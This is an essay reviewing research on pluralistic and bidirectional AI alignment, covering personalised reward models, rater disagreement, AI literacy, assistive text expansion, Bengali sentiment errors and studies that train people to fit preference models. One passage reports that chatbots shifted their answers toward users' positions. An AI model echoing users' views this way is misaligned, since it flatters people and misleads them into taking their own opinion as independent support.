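Jiang, Sorensen and colleagues, in *Can Language Models Reason about Individualistic Human Values and Preferences?*, warn that sorting people into demographic categories can stereotype them or hide their individual differences. They propose aligning systems with individuals instead. This is hard in practice because most people will judge only a few answers, which gives a system very little to learn from.

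*CoPL* (Choi et al., 2025) addresses this with collaborative filtering, the technique film services use to recommend titles based on the tastes of similar viewers. Suppose Ana and Ben have judged several of the same answers and mostly agreed. If Ana also preferred a short answer to a long one on a question Ben hasn't seen, Ben probably would too. The method represents users and answers as a graph, or network, so it can also use indirect connections between people who have judged none of the same answers.

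The method then fine-tunes a language model with small add-on modules that balance preferences users share against those specific to one user. It can adapt to a new user without further training. *CoPL*, an oral presentation at the Singapore workshop, reports better results than existing personalised reward models on the UltraFeedback-P dataset, for both widely shared and controversial preferences. The users in that dataset are simulated, with different groups caring about different qualities in an answer. Real people are less consistent, so the method still needs testing with them.

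### Keeping disagreement in the training data

Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) did use real people in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, a study outside the workshops. They asked 1,095 participants in the US and Germany to each rate five model responses for toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, stereotypical bias and helpfulness, producing 27,375 ratings. All the prompts related to gender, and the responses came from a model without safety filtering so that participants would see some objectionable ones.

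Raters differed in 85.3% of cases, but this counts even the gap between "agree" and "strongly agree" on a five-point scale. The differences between groups are more informative. Men rated the responses 18% less toxic than women did. Conservatives rated them about 27% more emotionally aware than liberals did, and Black participants rated them 44% more emotionally aware than White participants did. These percentages come from a regression on ordered categories, so they probably describe the odds of a higher rating, not the average rating. *Whose View of Safety?* (Rastogi et al., 2025) also found that perceptions of harm in AI-generated images differed between demographic groups.

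People within each group also disagreed about toxicity. Agreement ranged from 0.33 among conservatives to 0.44 among Black participants, where 1 is perfect agreement. A rater's politics or gender therefore only weakly predicts how that person will judge a particular response.

Ali and colleagues then trained seven models on different selections of the ratings. GPT-4o-mini scored the models' outputs, and its scores agreed with human experts' 85% of the time. Models trained on women's ratings scored about 3.5 percentage points lower for toxicity than models trained on men's. Training on liberal rather than conservative participants' ratings raised emotional awareness scores by nearly 5 points, as did training on White rather than Black participants' ratings.

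The method of handling disagreement made a larger difference. The table shows how far toxicity fell compared with the same models before training.

| Ratings used for training | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Every individual rating | −0.242 |
| Average rating for each response | −0.229 |
| Majority vote | −0.158 |
| First rater only | −0.146 |
| Only responses on which all raters agreed | −0.039 |

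Keeping every rating reduced toxicity by 53% more than majority voting did. Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement contains useful information about safety, and that majority votes discard it. But averaging worked almost as well, and an average doesn't show who disagreed with whom, so most of the benefit seems to come from counting everyone's rating, whether or not the model can learn that people disagreed. The last method also left far less data to train on, which probably explains part of its poor result.

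Each trained model still behaves the same way towards everyone. Ali and colleagues say they studied how standard training merges different values, and did not try to build a system that represents them separately. Their result is a good reason to include minority opinions when setting a common standard, but a much weaker reason to set a separate standard for each group.

### Prejudice and conflicting values

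The main objection to eliciting values by group is that a group's values include its prejudices. In the Moral Machine data, every demographic group leaned towards sparing higher-status people over lower-status people, and fit people over large ones. A model that matched human choices perfectly would do the same. A developer who finds that unacceptable needs some standard besides agreement with people. Personalisation has the same problem, since a system that accurately learns one user's preferences will also learn any taste that user has for racist jokes.

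Ali and colleagues reply that including more people made their models safer. This held for the pooled ratings, but in the same study, training on men's ratings alone produced more toxic models than training on women's. Including every group in one standard may reduce harm even if adapting to each group separately increases it. Ali and colleagues also recommend regular audits of which groups dominate the data, and want technical experts to support democratic participation instead of replacing it.

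Fazelpour and Fleisher (2025), in *The Value of Disagreement in AI Design, Evaluation, and Alignment*, offer a more general answer. They object to developers suppressing disagreement *unjustifiably*, which still allows developers to overrule some views for good reasons. Their framework is meant to help developers work out when they have such reasons. A ban on racist jokes would be an easy case, while many of the gender-related responses in Ali and colleagues' study would be harder.

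*Culture in the Code* (2026), an anthropological critique, argues that proposals for larger datasets or "more inclusive algorithms" often leave the assumptions behind AI systems unexamined. Kim and colleagues' cultural personas illustrate the risk, because someone had to decide that Brazilians and Russians are "Western" and that Saudis and Japanese people belong together. More feedback from within those categories would not correct that decision.

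Conflicts between groups are even harder to resolve when the same decision applies to everyone. Two families can have different dinner plans, but a self-driving car that must hit one of two people cannot satisfy both those who would save the executive and those who would save the homeless person. Bravansky and colleagues suggest asking which values matter for self-driving cars, which would reveal this conflict but not resolve it.

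*Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (Stanczak and colleagues, 2025) draws on the ways societies already handle such conflicts, including social norms, economic mechanisms and contracts. ML Anthology lists this position paper under Bi-Align, as it does Kim and colleagues' and Choi and colleagues' papers, which brings the number of identifiable papers from Singapore to nine. Stanczak and colleagues argue that an AI system's objectives, like contracts, can't cover every situation. They see the gaps as an opportunity to involve people in alignment, and call for interfaces that let them take part. For the car, that might mean a public process that sets one rule in advance, whatever the passenger's politics. Some people would still disagree with the rule, but they would know who made it and how to challenge it.

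## The case for helping people understand, steer and test AI

A chatbot can pass all its developers' tests and still cause problems when people use it. Users know what they wanted from an answer and what they did with it, but developers rarely do. Supporters of this view therefore want alignment research to cover what people understand about a system, how they can correct it, and how it affects them over months of use.

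Better training does not remove the need to help people understand, steer and test AI, and may even increase it. A parent will check every dinner suggestion if one in five contains nuts, but if only one in five hundred does, the parent may have stopped checking long before that one arrives.

*Co-Constructing Alignment* argues that most alignment methods treat users as passive recipients of values specified by others. The researchers ran a participatory workshop, using diaries of misalignment, to learn how users understand these problems and how they would like to help solve them.

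### Influence in both directions

In their CHI proposal, Shen and colleagues cite two studies of how people and chatbots affect each other. Neither is an accepted Bi-Align paper, and workshop organisers co-wrote both.

For *Beyond One-Way Influence* (2025), Yuyang Jiang, Longjie Guo and colleagues recruited over 250 people to consider controversial topics. Some read fixed statements, while others talked to a standard chatbot or a personalised one. People's opinions barely changed, while the chatbots' answers shifted more, towards the user's position. Personalisation increased both shifts.

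If a user argues for a view for ten minutes and the chatbot starts to agree, the user may take this as independent support when the chatbot is mostly repeating the user's own view. Knowing that chatbots do this is a simple part of AI literacy, the knowledge people need to use, question and judge AI systems.

In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), Cathy Mengying Fang, Auren Liu and colleagues randomly assigned nearly 1,000 people to use a chatbot by text or voice, with different kinds of conversation, for four weeks. People who used it more each day tended to be lonelier, more emotionally dependent on it and less sociable with other people. But participants chose how much to use it, so the randomisation does not show whether heavy use made people lonelier or lonelier people used it more. Either way, developers who tested only the quality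 of the chatbot's answers would miss this pattern.

### Reading what a model writes

*Bidirectional Alignment for Inclusive Narrative Generation*, the Singapore paper on model-written stories about marginalised communities, takes its two cases from authors who wrote about women largely missing from the historical record.

In *A Room of One's Own* (1929), Virginia Woolf invents Judith Shakespeare, a sister as gifted as William who gets no schooling, runs away to the theatre and kills herself. Woolf had to invent her because historians had recorded so little about ordinary Elizabethan women. Saidiya Hartman's essay *Venus in Two Acts* (2008) is about an enslaved girl called Venus, whose name survives in a murder case against the captain of a slave ship. Hartman considered imagining a friendship between Venus and another girl who died on the ship, but was wary of inventing a consoling story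 that the records could not support.

The paper argues that language models learn the biases in such records and reproduce them. Better training can only partly fix this, because a developer can filter insults out of the training data but can't add the diary that Venus never had the chance to write. A model asked for her story can still write a fluent one, and its style won't show how little evidence supports it.

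The paper therefore calls for critical readers as well as better models. A reader who knows that evidence is missing can treat the story as invented and question its assumptions. Developers could help by having the model label invented details, but readers would still need to understand why the labels matter.

The paper argues from literary cases and does not measure whether teaching AI literacy helps readers notice these gaps. Researchers could test this by teaching half of a group of readers about gaps in archives, giving everyone model-written histories with invented details, and comparing how many of those details each half finds.

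Some evidence indicates that how a system presents information can improve people's reasoning. The CHI proposal cites *Don't Just Tell Me, Ask Me* (2023), in which Valdemar Danry and colleagues found that people judged logic more accurately when an AI system framed its explanations as questions instead of stating causes. Judging logic is a different skill from spotting a gap in an archive, but the finding suggests that designers can encourage critical reading as well as teach it.

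### Steering a model that speaks for someone

Understanding a model's mistakes is more useful if people can also correct them. Being able to correct them matters a great deal when the model produces a person's own speech.

People with severe speech and movement impairments, such as those caused by the nerve disease ALS, can type with their eyes at about ten words a minute, compared with about 150 for ordinary speech. In their paper for the Barcelona workshop, Lacosse and colleagues want to narrow this gap with a language model that expands initials into full sentences. But initials are ambiguous. The letters h-w-t-g-o-a-p could stand for "he wanted to go out and play" or "how we think governs our actual perception".

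Lacosse and colleagues tested how much context helps, using two datasets. One had 150 short conversations about photographs, written by crowdworkers with assigned personalities. For each item in the other, artificial dataset, software picked a situation, a motive for speaking, an emotion and a level of explicitness, and a language model wrote a sentence to match. The researchers then cut each word to its first letter, except for ten common words such as "the" and "not".

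Google's Gemini 3 Pro generated five possible sentences for each abbreviation, with varying amounts of context. A smaller open model, OLMo 2, judged whether any of the five meant the same as the original.

Context doubled the success rate to 73% for the opening lines of the photograph conversations, though only the step of listing the objects in the picture brought a significant gain. Replies were easier because Gemini also had the previous line, and context raised their success rate by about 13 percentage points. On the artificial dataset, success reached 88% but fell by 17 points when the researchers withheld the motive, emotion and explicitness.

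The 88% is probably optimistic, because the motives and emotions that helped Gemini guess the sentences had also been the instructions for writing them. A real device would have to infer the user's emotion or ask about it, and asking would use up some of the time that the abbreviations save.

The experiments also had no human participants. In practice, the user would choose from the five suggestions, which is an important safeguard because "p s" could mean either "please stop" or "please stay". But reading five sentences takes time and effort, and a tired user might settle for one that is nearly right. That user would be adapting to the model by giving up some control over what they say. A study with users should measure both how fast people communicate and how often they accept a sentence they did not quite mean.

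Lacosse and colleagues also compared two ways of giving context to a model, using OLMo 2 because they could change its internal workings. The simpler way is to put the context in the prompt. The other, activation steering, alters the model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. The researchers ran the model with and without the context and recorded the difference at the last token:

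v = h(with context) − h(without context)

They then left the context out of the prompt and added the difference back while the model was writing:

h′ = h + αv

Here h is the model's usual activations, h′ is the altered version and α sets the strength of the change. For motive, emotion and explicitness, steering the model's earlier layers worked about as well as prompting. For objects, prompting and steering a later layer worked best. Lacosse and colleagues suggest that early steering affects how a sentence is expressed without determining its content, while specifying the object the speaker means requires a more direct signal.

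They propose combining the two methods, but prompts make the system easier to correct. If the device wrongly decides that the user is angry, the user can find the word "angry" in a prompt and delete it. Activations are lists of thousands of numbers that nobody can edit this way, so a device that steered them would need a separate control for emotion.

### Testing in the user's own language

Some faults affect only people who speak a particular language, or speak it in a particular way. *Cross-Lingual Sentiment Misalignment* (2026), whose acceptance by a Bi-Align workshop is unconfirmed, looks for such faults in four multilingual models. It compares how positive or negative each model rates pairs of Bengali and English sentences with the same meaning.

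One compressed model mistook positive sentiment for negative, or the reverse, in 28.7% of cases. Models also exaggerated or weakened the feeling in Bengali sentences compared with the English versions. A regional model's errors were 57% larger on formal Bengali than on modern colloquial Bengali.

These errors can be hard for users to trace because developers use similar models as safety filters and reward models, which users don't see. If a filter treats someone's formal, polite Bengali as hostile, that person may learn to write casually or switch to English. This helps the user but hides the fault from the developer, whose records then show fewer problems with formal Bengali. The study measured models, not users, so it does not show how often people change their language.

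The paper recommends adding measures of "Affective Stability" to future benchmarks to detect and penalise reversals of sentiment. Users could also help find faults that benchmarks miss. The CHI proposal cites a 2025 study by Snehal Prabhudesai and colleagues in which students audited language models. Such audits would be most useful if they included people who use formal Bengali, since developers who test only colloquial Bengali would miss the regional model's main weakness.

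### When people adapt to the algorithm

The Bengali speaker who switches to English illustrates the main objection to "aligning humans to AI". A company could use the phrase to excuse making its customers work around a faulty product, or manipulating them into wanting what the product offers. *Position* uses it to mean supporting people as they adjust to AI, which is more benign, but a developer could describe almost any attempt to change users as support.

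Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) deliberately changed how people give feedback, which makes their study, *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, a good test case, though it has no stated connection to Bi-Align. Participants learned a game in which a delivery vehicle loses a point for each move, gains one for each coin and gains 50 for reaching its destination. They were then shown pairs of short routes and said which route in each pair they preferred.

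There are at least two reasonable ways to choose. One is to count the points the vehicle gains on the route, which researchers call partial return. The other is regret, or how much the vehicle's decisions cost it compared with the best possible play:

regret = best total from the start − (points gained on the route + best total from where it ends)

Suppose the vehicle starts five moves from its destination, there are only two coins on the map, and the best possible total is 45. Route A spends three moves going the wrong way and picks up both coins, for a total of −1. Route B spends three moves going towards the destination, for a total of −3. Route A has more points so far, but it leaves the vehicle eight moves away, with at most 42 points still to gain, so its regret is 45 − (−1 + 42) = 4. Route B leaves up to 48 points to gain, so its regret is 45 − (−3 + 48) = 0, and its decisions are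 better.

An RLHF algorithm that assumes people choose by counting points will misinterpret the choices of someone who judges the decisions instead. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried to make people's choices fit the algorithm's formula, rather than taking the usual approach of finding a better formula for how people choose. The table shows how well this worked. A "clear" shift is one that would occur less than 1% of the time if the intervention had no effect.

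| What the researchers changed | People per group | Shift towards counting points | Shift towards judging decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Showed the relevant score beside each route | 39 to 43 | Clear | Clear |
| Taught people the rule | 10 | Clear | Clear |
| Taught the rule, then asked about a different game | 10 | Clear | None |
| Reworded the question | 9 | Small | Too small to be reliable |

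The rewording was slight. Instead of "Which path do you prefer?", some participants saw "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" and others saw "Which path reflects better decision-making?" Wording could also have unintended effects. In a version of the game where tunnels led to random places, a question meant to make people think about expected results significantly shifted their answers towards judging decisions instead.

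The researchers then trained reward models on the answers. Most interventions improved the resulting behaviour in the game, but teaching people to count points made that behaviour worse when they were judging the same game. Those participants had followed the rule more closely, so an algorithm may not learn what people want even when their answers fit its assumptions.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues designed the interventions to leave people's values alone and change only how they turned their goals into choices. They also examined whether the lessons had simply taught people more about the scoring, and concluded that this did not explain the results. But the goal was the game's score, which the researchers had taught everyone. The participants' own values played almost no part, so the study could not show whether similar training would change those values.

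Goals would be much harder to separate from choices outside a game. If developers taught people to judge a chatbot's medical advice by its immediate outcomes, those people might come to care less about its long-term effects. There would be no official score to show whether the training had clarified their views or replaced them. Researchers could check by asking people about their priorities before and after the training. They could also explain its purpose so that people could refuse it.

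The best defence of this research is that no way of asking people for their judgements is completely neutral. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite earlier studies in which people changed their judgements because they believed they were training a system, sometimes overriding their own view to teach it a norm. If the question always has some influence, developers should study that influence openly. This justifies testing and disclosing the wording, but not choosing whatever wording is most convenient for the algorithm.

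The objection about burden is harder to answer. In the different game, people who had learned to judge decisions reported more trouble concentrating and following the rule than those who had learned to count points. The researchers suspect the lessons tired them out. Yet even untrained people's choices fitted the decision rule better than trained people's choices fitted the points rule, so developers could have used the decision rule and skipped the lessons. Counting points makes the algorithm simpler, but it shifts work from developers to the people being trained.

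### Adaptation with simulated partners

A better reason to ask people to adapt to AI would be that they achieve more when they and the AI both adapt. *Co-Alignment* (Li and Song, 2025) reports gains of this kind, but with a simulated partner in place of a human.

In the main task, an AI agent has to cross a grid of 64 squares while seeing only the nine around it. Its partner sees the whole map and sends short messages such as directions and numbers. In the two-way version, both can change how they communicate, and an "instructor" program helps the partner. In the comparison version, only the AI adapts. The two-way pairs reached the goal 85.5% of the time, compared with 70.3% for the others, and took about 54 steps instead of 60.

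The comparison does not isolate the benefit of mutual adaptation, because the one-way version also lacked the instructor and other parts of the system. Li and Song also report 23% better robustness under unfamiliar conditions. But in those conditions they had programmed the partner to garble messages twice as often if it had no instructor, which may have created part of the advantage. The main result is also hard to reconcile with their tests of variants of the system, the best of which succeeded only 15.6% of the time.

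Li and Song address the worry about manipulation by setting a "budget" for each side, with a penalty if its behaviour moves too far from where it started. The human budget is meant to limit how much the system can change the person. They could calculate this change exactly because their simulated partner is a neural network with known probabilities for every action. Nobody has those probabilities for a real person, and a limit on the amount of change would penalise learning to catch the AI's mistakes as much as learning to ignore them. Li and Song acknowledge that their budgets do not settle the ethical question of how far AI may influence people's thinking, and that they have yet to test the method with people or over long periods.
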